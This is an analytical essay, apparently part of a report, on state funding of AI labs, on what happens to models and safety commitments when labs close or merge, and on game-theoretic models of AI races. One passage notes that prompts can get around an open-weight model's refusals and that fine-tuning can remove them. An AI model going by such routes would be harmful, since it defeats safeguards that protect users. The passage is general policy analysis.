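| Support | What it gives the lab | What can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Research costs for a fixed period | The programme's end date, or missed targets | The Fifth Generation project |
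| State purchases | Revenue and experienced users | Budget cuts, or a change of policy | DARPA and the Connection Machine |
| State shareholding | Cash that the lab need not repay | Refusal to join the next round, or a new government that sells | Canada and Cohere |
| Public computing | Chips it could not otherwise afford | A cancelled project, or chips that grow old | South Korea's model contest |
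| Protected demand | Customers who can't easily choose a foreign lab | A trade deal, or new rules | China's home market |

An election can end support before a lab receives any of it. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It said the previous government had announced them without setting the money aside. Ministers revived the Edinburgh machine in June 2025, but a ten-month delay is long for an AI lab, since Zhipu released five or six models in about that much time.

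Protected demand lasts longer because it costs the government little and needs no annual vote. China requires public chatbots to pass an official review, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, so Chinese labs mostly compete with one another for Chinese users. This helps the labs as a group but doesn't guarantee that any one of them survives. StepFun had the same protection as Moonshot and still couldn't find users for its assistant.

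### Germany's hope had almost no revenue

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. They trained their own language model, Luminous, and sold it to companies and public authorities that wanted to see which sources an answer came from. The city of Heidelberg used the technology for Lumi, an assistant that answers residents' questions.

In November 2023, Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of $500 million. The backers included Bosch, SAP and Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, welcomed the round and said that good European regulation would achieve little without European companies.

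Less than a quarter of the money was an ordinary investment. German business journalists found that about €110 million had bought shares, while €300 million was research funding for a subsidiary and €60 million was promised orders. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, puts Aleph Alpha's total venture funding at about $126 million, which is consistent with the €110 million figure. In 2023, the company lost €18.9 million on revenue of less than €1 million.

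At that rate of loss, €110 million would have lasted nearly six years. But the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million by Cottier and colleagues' estimate, so Aleph Alpha could survive but had far too little money to compete. Public authorities didn't close the gap. Politicians often praised the company, but its sales were less than €1 million, so hardly any ministry or city can have bought much from it.

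Andrulis concluded in 2024 that a European language model was not enough of a business, and Aleph Alpha turned to PhariaAI, its software for running other models. The company still trained some models of its own. Deutscher describes it as a developer of small language models, and in October 2026 it released Kolibri, an open-weight model for German and English. If a lab is a company that trains new general models, Aleph Alpha may still be one, though it is not near the frontier.

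### Why Cohere wanted Aleph Alpha

Cohere had a much larger business, with revenue of $240 million in 2025, according to Deutscher. Governments had also taken steps that favored a merger. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) followed a joint announcement by the two countries in December 2025. When the companies presented their plan in April, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called it just the beginning of a broader push for sovereign AI (AI that a country can use without foreign permission). His German counterpart said he was open to further alliances, Mukherjee and Pasquini reported.

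Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a final merger agreement on September 16, 2026. According to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), the combined company will have more than 1,000 employees, headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and a research centre in Heidelberg. Weinbach will lead its research. The merger still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year.

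Aleph Alpha's shareholders are due to receive about 10% of a company with a reported value of $20 billion. That stake is worth $2 billion on paper, a very large amount for a firm whose last known annual revenue was under €1 million. Cohere presumably wanted something other than Aleph Alpha's sales. The announcement, Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), mentions Aleph Alpha's research and its "deep institutional relationships", and the deal also included €500 million from Schwarz Group.

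Schwarz will also supply the new company with computing through its cloud business, StackIT, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网. The report says the group is building a German data centre for 100,000 AI chips. Some of the €500 million Schwarz is investing may therefore return to it as payment for computing, much as happens when Microsoft or Nvidia invests in a lab.

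### What Canada gets for its C$1.6 billion

In March 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) finalised up to C$240 million in funding for Cohere's C$725 million project to obtain computing capacity in the country. In June 2026, the government announced that it would also buy shares in promising AI companies to create "national champions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026).

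On October 29, Prime Minister Mark Carney committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere. His office's statement, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), calls this a commercial investment alongside private investors, and the terms at least partly support that description. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Schwarz led the round, that Nvidia took part, and that Cohere hopes to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, including the new money. If the round reaches its target, Canada will provide less than a quarter of it and own about 4.5% of the company.

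But Canada got things in return that an ordinary investor would not usually ask for. Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and to invest about US$1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. That is slightly more than the government's US$1.14 billion, so Canada has in effect arranged for an equal amount to be spent at home. Solomon later said the purpose of such stakes was to stop AI companies from leaving (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*).

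Such a promise could limit Cohere's options if business went badly. Canada could hardly let it sell itself or its team to a larger American company after paying to keep it in the country. The government would then have to invest again or watch Cohere shrink.

Cohere isn't in that position for now. Dina reports that its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts) grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. But investors valued it at US$20.5 billion before the new money, about 85 times its 2025 revenue, so they are paying for sales it has yet to make to governments and regulated companies.

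### Mistral raised €3 billion without a merger

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, when Aleph Alpha was four years old. In September 2026, a week before the Cohere agreement, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion (C$33.7 billion, by BetaKit's conversion). That is nearly as much as Cohere hopes to be worth after merging with Aleph Alpha and raising its whole round.

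Mistral has had state help too. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, was an early shareholder, and the French armed forces have signed a framework agreement to use its models. Mistral also benefited from fear of depending on America. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that after the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. BetaKit considers Cohere and Mistral the only leading labs outside the United States and China, so European buyers who share this fear have few alternatives.

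But Aleph Alpha had offered them a European alternative years earlier, and few bought it. The most important difference was probably the product, since political goodwill is easier to turn into sales when customers already want the model. Mistral published small, efficient open-weight models from its first year, and developers all over the world used them. Other governments build on them too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) that Mistral's models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common foundation for national AI models, after Meta's Llama.

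### South Korea eliminates labs on purpose

South Korea has tried to avoid backing the wrong team by making several compete. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams for the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project and offered them computing power, data and help with paying researchers. Their target was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the best recent foreign models. The ministry planned to drop a team about every six months until two were left in 2027.

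Teams also had to train their models from scratch. In the first evaluation, test results counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' judgements for 35 and users' judgements for 25.

| Team | Main model and its parameters | Result, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE, 236 billion | First place |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1, 519 billion | Continued |
| Upstage | Solar Open, 102 billion | Continued |
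| NC AI | VAETKI, about 100 billion | Eliminated on points |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X, 32 billion | Eliminated for using foreign weights |

The ministry unexpectedly eliminated Naver, which runs the country's largest search engine. It decided that Naver had broken the independence rule by taking its system's image-processing component, including the weights, from Alibaba's Qwen. Because two teams had been eliminated instead of one, the ministry reopened a place. Naver and NC AI declined to try again. In February, Motif Technologies, a much smaller start-up, won the place and brought the contest back to four teams.

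The independence rule makes sense if the aim is to have people in Korea who can build a model without help, but it is a strange way to catch up because it rules out one of the cheapest shortcuts. The rule does allow borrowing from published designs, and SK Telecom did plenty of it. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online index of government-backed projects, records that A.X K1 combines a mixture of experts with multi-head latent attention, the memory-saving method that DeepSeek introduced.

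CNAS also gives enough detail to estimate how large the effort was. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens, and 33 billion of its parameters are active for each one. By the usual formula, that required

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ calculations,

or about 60% of what DeepSeek had used for V3 a year earlier. It took 1,024 to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips around 73 days, which comes to between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours. This is a serious training run, but Kimi K3, which came out about seven months after A.X K1, has more than five times as many parameters.

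SK Telecom bought those chips itself, although it also received government grants. The largest companies therefore depend on the contest less than it seems. Elimination takes away public support and some pride, but Naver can still pay for its models with its search business. Upstage and Motif have no such business, so elimination would hurt them far more. The ministry could best learn which labs depend on the state by watching what happens to the small ones after they lose.

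### Abu Dhabi can pay but still needs American chips

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which opened in Abu Dhabi in 2020, has never had to look for customers because it belongs to the emirate's government. In September 2023, it released Falcon 180B, then one of the most capable open-weight models in the world. TII trained the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens. Falcon used all its parameters for each token, so training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. V3 came out 15 months later and was much better, because TII had the computing power but not yet the methods that made V3 efficient.

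TII then turned to small models that can run on modest hardware. The largest version of Falcon 3, from December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, down from 180 billion 15 months earlier. The largest Falcon-H1, from May 2025, had 34 billion. There are good reasons to build small models, and TII's are respectable for their size. But steady funding from the state also let TII change its goal without having to explain the retreat to investors, as a start-up would have had to.

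The government's wealth has also not made the lab independent of the United States. TII's funding doesn't depend on elections, but an official in Washington could stop its next shipment of chips. TII trained Falcon 180B on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and that it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to technology. The American company Oracle operates Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" cloud, which, according to CNAS, cost $3.54 billion and has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

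### DeepSeek let the state in after it had succeeded

DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised about 50 billion yuan and made it China's most valuable AI start-up, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). Liang Wenfeng put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, more than any other investor, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). People had expected the Big Fund, a state fund for the chip industry, to lead the round instead.

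Jiang puts DeepSeek's value after the round at about 400 billion yuan, or $59 billion. If everyone paid the same price, the other investors got only about 7.5% of the company for their 30 billion yuan. Liang had warned them that DeepSeek would work only on what made its models more intelligent.

State-backed institutions joined Chinese technology companies in DeepSeek's October round, which raised nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. That brought DeepSeek's total to more than $23 billion in five months. Private investors were eager and Liang could afford to put in billions himself, so the state wasn't rescuing the company. DeepSeek probably welcomed state investors because it wants to build very large data centres with scarce Chinese chips, and friends in government may help it get land, electricity and a good place in Huawei's queue.

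State shareholders also create a risk for DeepSeek. Washington has held off adding the lab to the Entity List, but if it reconsiders, the state money will make it harder for DeepSeek to present itself as an ordinary private company.

### Time is easier to buy than capability

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the best available source on what governments get for their money, though it leaves out the United States and China. Its first edition, in April 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions (Chavez, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 2026). The August update covered 184 projects in 67 countries.

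The index can't show how long state-backed labs last. It records projects that governments start, and in January 2023 it contained only one, so nearly all of them are too new to have failed. Its spending figures also combine money already spent with money that ministers have only promised.

The data on these projects are more useful for judging independence than survival. More than three-fifths of the projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose their starting model, 14 used Llama. A government that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips, so it still depends on American suppliers. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) studied India and the Emirates and similarly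 concluded that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, though they need not rely entirely on either great power.

Even with this partial independence, a country that already has chips and a model's weights can keep running the model if a foreign lab withdraws its service or closes. It has trouble only when it needs newer chips or a better model.

State money has done least for capability. As of June 2026, CNAS counted 21 projects that train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All of them lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have produced models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. Such models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a publicly funded model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model outperformed one of Meta's Llama models at the task. But Ticino needed a reliable translator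 that it could run itself, and very few customers would pay frontier prices for one.

Governments often fund projects that private investors won't, so many state-backed labs would have been weak anyway, and their results don't show that state support makes labs worse. DeepSeek and Mistral have the opposite selection bias. Both were successful before they received most of their money, so their later results will be little evidence of what the state contributed. South Korea comes closest to a fair test because several teams started together under the same rules, but it has too few teams to support firm conclusions.

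State support seems to keep labs running longer fairly reliably, as it did for ICOT and TII. How much this helps depends on whether the lab uses the time to find customers who would stay without the subsidy. Thinking Machines had about a decade and didn't find enough. Cohere has a better chance because it already has 300 customers, including several large banks and telecommunications companies. Its Canadian state funding also comes alongside money from private investors, who will notice if sales stop growing.

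Foreign governments that want their own models can also help keep a lab in business. According to CNAS, Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with technical help from 01.AI, reportedly on a Chinese base model. 01.AI had already given up its own largest training runs.

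## What happens to models and safety promises when a lab fades?

On August 10, 2026, 01.AI closed its public developer platform to new customers and said it would switch off access to its models at the end of September 3, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. Developers who relied on those models had 24 days to move to another supplier and until December 3 to reclaim unspent credit. The company wanted to concentrate on large businesses and was not in financial trouble, and in October state-backed investors put in hundreds of millions of yuan, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026).

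Despite the shutdown, developers can still get 01.AI's open-weight Yi models from Hugging Face or use them through Microsoft's cloud, according to Daily News' *01.AI to Shut Down Public Developer Platform to Focus on Enterprise Solutions*, a news digest. But 01.AI never published the weights of Yi-Lightning, its flagship model of late 2024, so closing the platform seems to have left the public with no way to use it.

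### Switching off a closed model

A closed model's weights stay on computers that the lab controls. Customers' programs send text to the lab for the model to answer, so they stop working when the lab stops replying. Successful labs regularly retire old models, but they usually give more notice than 01.AI did. OpenAI gave developers about three months to move off GPT-4o, according to VentureBeat, which noted that products needing fast answers might require extra tuning and testing. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows a notice period of about six months for several image models removed on December 1, 2026. When OpenAI gave up its video generator Sora, it closed the app in April but kept the developer service running until September 24, TechInformed reported.

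Phind, a search engine for programmers, gave no notice. According to *AI Graveyard*, an online list of discontinued AI tools, it shut down on January 16, 2026, just over a month after raising $10 million, and deleted its users' data two weeks later. These are only a few cases, but the difference makes sense because OpenAI wants developers to move to its next model, while a company leaving the business has little to gain from keeping an old service running.

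User data is at risk of being deleted or sold. In a bankruptcy, customer records may be among the few things worth selling, though privacy law limits what a buyer can do with them.

A lab can keep a retired model's weights in case it wants to bring the model back. Anthropic has promised to do this for every model it has released to the public, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. The promise is for at least the company's lifetime, so it doesn't guarantee that the weights will be kept if Anthropic closes.

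### Why nobody can recall open weights

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how hard it is to withdraw a model after publication. Runway, a New York start-up that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published this version in October 2022. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the model. They recommended that, where feasible, websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that had no added safety measures. Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people had saved the file and soon uploaded it again.

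Open-weight models are also harder to fix. The owner of a closed model can change it for every user at once. If a lab improves an open-weight model, each user has to install the new version, and some will prefer the old one. If the lab has stopped training models, there may be no new version.

Some flaws can still be fixed without the original lab. Other developers usually maintain the software that loads and runs the weights, which is where many security holes are. But if someone discovers a prompt that reliably gets around a model's refusals, the fix may be more training, which most users don't have the chips or skills to do. Meanwhile, a malicious user can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

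In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open weights suit governments because no vendor can take them away. But he points out that a model becomes outdated as the world changes, so a government that relied on a vanished lab's weights would eventually have to pay for retraining or switch to another lab's model.

### Who is responsible for a model after a deal?

What happens to a lab's obligations depends largely on the form of the deal. If a buyer purchases the lab's shares, the lab usually continues as a subsidiary and keeps its contracts, debts and legal duties. If two companies merge, the surviving company normally takes on the obligations of both. A buyer that purchases only certain assets can often leave old debts with the seller.

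In a licence-and-hire deal, the original lab stays responsible for its products, as Inflection does for Pi, even though most of the people who understand them have left. The large company is responsible for what it builds with the licensed technology. Someone harmed by the old product may try to sue both companies, as parents did with Character.AI and Google, but a court has to find a reason to hold the larger one responsible.

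After a lab closes, people with claims against it have to share any remaining money with its other creditors. Once the company no longer legally exists, they usually have nobody to sue. An October 2026 opinion column, 钛媒体's *2000 万月活也救不活，AI 情感陪伴界“纯元”驾崩*, treats Character.AI as bankrupt. One column is thin evidence, but if the column is right, anyone with an unsettled claim will have more reason to pursue Google.

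### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. These duties apply wherever the provider is located, as AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for following copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Most open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties.

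Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The rules for new models took effect on August 2, 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to demand information or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

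A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For DeepSeek's V3, that would mean training on about 4.9 trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Even above the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

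Thousands of companies can therefore use versions of a vanished lab's model without any of them becoming responsible for the original. They may have other duties under the Act if they use the model in a product, especially a high-risk one, such as software that screens job applicants. 01.AI is probably in this position now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* that the company fine-tunes open-weight models and adds data software for businesses.

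The Act requires member states to arrange for the documentation of high-risk systems to remain available to regulators if the provider goes bankrupt or stops operating. It has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. The closest requirement is that a provider from outside the EU must appoint a European representative, who keeps the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release. Most open-weight models are exempt from this requirement, even though they are the most likely to outlast their developers.

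The Act also does not require anyone to take over a vanished provider's duty to reduce risks, and it does not transfer that duty to a company that has hired the provider's team. The Commission could order a recall of an open-weight model, and Hugging Face could take the file down, but neither could remove the copies on people's own computers.

A new EU directive on product liability partly fills the gap for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can seek compensation without proving negligence. A company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. If the liable company no longer exists, member states may compensate victims through a public scheme but don't have to.

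### Twenty companies made the same promise

Safety promises are easier to track than legal duties because so many companies signed the same one. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, MiniMax, 01.AI and Magic, an American coding-model start-up, joined in February 2025.

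Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris that same month. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

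| Signatory | Still trains general models? | Published a framework? | Who holds the promise now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Same company |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Same company |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Same company, merging with Aleph Alpha |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Same company |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Same company |
| IBM | Yes | Partly: a summary of existing practices | Same company |
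| Inflection AI | Unclear | No | Same company, without its original team |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Same company |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Same company |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Same company |
| Naver | Yes | Yes | Same company |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Same company |
| Samsung | Unclear | Partly: for AI on its devices | Same company |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No | Same institute |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | xAI; its new owner, SpaceX, never signed |
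| Zhipu | Yes | No | Same company |
| 01.AI | No | No | Same company |
| Magic | Unclear | Yes | Same company |
| MiniMax | Yes | No | Same company |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Same company |

Of the 20 signatories, 16 still train general models, one has stopped and the status of the other three is unclear. Twelve published a framework, two published something narrower and six published nothing. No other company has publicly taken over a signatory's promise.

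*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names the same 12 publishers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), also found 12. The lists in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* show the same six companies without a framework in March and December 2025, so none of them had published late by then. Mistral and Zhipu had still not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety.

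Fading can explain at most two of the six failures, those of Inflection and 01.AI. The other four companies still train models, and Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax have raised large sums. Zhipu's chief executive even signed a public call in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence. Of the 16 companies that clearly still train general models, 11 published a framework, compared with one of the four that don't clearly do so. Four companies are too few for this large difference to prove much.

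### Inflection signed after its founders had left

Inflection signed safety commitments in Seoul two months after its deal with Microsoft, so its new management was promising to control the risks of frontier models just as the company was turning away from building them.

Such a promise can also lapse easily under the Seoul text, which covers only "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. As a lab falls behind, its new models no longer meet the definition, and most of the promise stops applying without any announcement. Inflection missed the deadline for publishing a framework. It could argue that it had no frontier model to write about, but that would make it hard to explain why it signed.

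The commitments also have no procedure for leaving or for passing the promise to a successor, and they have no end date. By contrast, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which Cohere and Nvidia signed, were meant to last until regulations covered much the same issues. The list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) last changed on February 7, 2025, a year before SpaceX bought xAI and 18 months before 01.AI closed its platform.

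When a lab's researchers leave for another company, the effect on safety depends a lot on the new employer. Inflection's loss of its team did not necessarily make anyone less safe. Its researchers went to Microsoft, which had also signed the Seoul commitments and did publish a framework, so their later work came under a more detailed policy than Inflection ever published. The core of 01.AI's pretraining team moved to Alibaba, which never signed the commitments and had no published framework by mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found.

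xAI has the opposite problem to Inflection's, since its framework exists but the people behind it may not. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave it a failing grade overall. They also found no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. Buying a lab does not fix this unless the new owner hires people to do the work.

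California has turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Its Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A frontier developer is a company that has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and it counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. SpaceX's revenue therefore counts towards xAI's total. Inflection and 01.AI are almost certainly too small, so the law does nothing about the promises they left unfulfilled.

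### Do labs that survive keep their promises?

A lab that survives may still drop its safety promises. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, becoming the first company with a policy of this kind. It committed to strengthen its safeguards as its models reached certain levels of capability, and to pause if the safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors didn't. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful labs carried on.

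Anthropic can argue that the Seoul commitments allow this, because the text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Critics can answer that the promise not to build a model that is too dangerous had no exception for competition. I think the critics' reading is closer to what the public was told in 2024, even if the wording allows Anthropic's.

Anthropic was not the only company to weaken its pledge. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the 12 published policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had both. By mid-2026, the first four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, which did not grade Microsoft or G42. At most two of the 20 signatories may therefore still have the kind of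 policy that the Seoul text describes, and both are less prominent as model developers than the other four.

A lab can also keep its policy and dispute what it means. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson, asked about new risk evaluations, replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

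These retreats matter more than Inflection's missing document, because the leading labs build the most capable models. But outsiders can still question a lab that survives. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could compare Anthropic's old and new policies, criticise the change and ask the company to reverse it. They still gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade among the nine companies. California's law also requires a large developer to publish and justify any important change to its framework within 30 days, though it doesn't prevent the change.

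## Does turnover among labs make the AI race more dangerous?

An AI race is stable if no developer gains much by cutting its safety work and if agreements between developers hold when labs join, leave or change owners. The Seoul commitments met neither condition, since leading labs weakened their pledges and the text did not cover signatories that closed or changed owners.

Turnover affects both conditions. It changes how many labs compete and how closely matched they are, which changes how much each lab gains by taking a risk. It also changes who must consent to an agreement.

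### A race in which precautions slow a team down

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), an eight-page report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is

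score = c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values the outcome at 1 if it builds a safe AI, at 1 − *e* if a rival does, and at 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

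The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 1, the most capable team possible, taking every precaution, would only tie with the least capable team taking none. At µ = 4 it would win easily.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team would do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But its own AI also becomes riskier. That matters only if the team wins, so with *n* teams the cost is ε ÷ *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

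s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With five teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. A sixth team would raise it to 67%, and with only four teams it would be 50%.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses

s = x ÷ (en − e + 1)

again up to full safety, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the best team always wins, and it lowers its safety just enough to make competing unattractive to the runner-up. With a lead of ∆, it chooses

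s = ∆ ÷ e

At *e* = 0.5, the best team can take every precaution if its lead is 0.5. Its safety falls to 0.2 if its lead is 0.1, and to 0 if it is tied.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the total risk of disaster:

| What teams know | Risk if µ is small | Risk if µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n+1)(en−e+1)), for µ < en−e+1 | (en−e+1)ⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
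| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), for µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) |

At an enmity of 0.5, which the report uses for several of its graphs, the formulas give these risks:

| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 4 | 5 teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

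More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Greater enmity between teams always increases the risk. For two teams at µ = 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 0% to 50% if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. In the other two information cases, the risk rises to 67%.

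The surprising result is that ignorance is always at least as safe as either kind of knowledge, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to take risks.

### What happens when labs can come and go?

In this model, no team enters, gives up or merges. There is also only one race, so a careless team can't lose customers or partners before the next one. The model treats each team's capability as independent of the others', but real newcomers copy the leader's methods and tend to end up just behind it. When capabilities are public, the race is most dangerous with a rival that close.

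Later models fill some of these gaps. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers that compete over many rounds and share the income from their products in each one. The more often the winner skipped its precautions, the greater the chance of a disaster. However, the model still assumes that both developers stay in the race until the end.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how fast labs would go during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A month's delay gives safety research more time, but it also postpones each lab's profits and may let a rival win. In Gan's model, a lab accepts the delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least

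N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the prize for winning as a share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. For three labs, the threshold for accepting a delay is about 8.3% a month. If a rule bound all three equally, the threshold would be only 0.25%, because no lab would lose ground by waiting.

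Gan assumes that with three racing labs, the takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, then models how these figures change under other arrangements. With two labs, the takeoff would last about 28 months and the risk would be 53%. With four or five, it would last under 15 months and the risk would be 81%. Under a common rule, it would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

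These figures are based on the assumption that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, from one lab to five.

Gan's model also keeps the same labs throughout the takeoff, so the comparison is between races with different numbers of labs. If one lab closes whenever another opens, the number stays the same and neither model predicts any change. Such turnover might still matter, mainly because each new lab would have to sign any existing agreement.

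### Newcomers with little to lose

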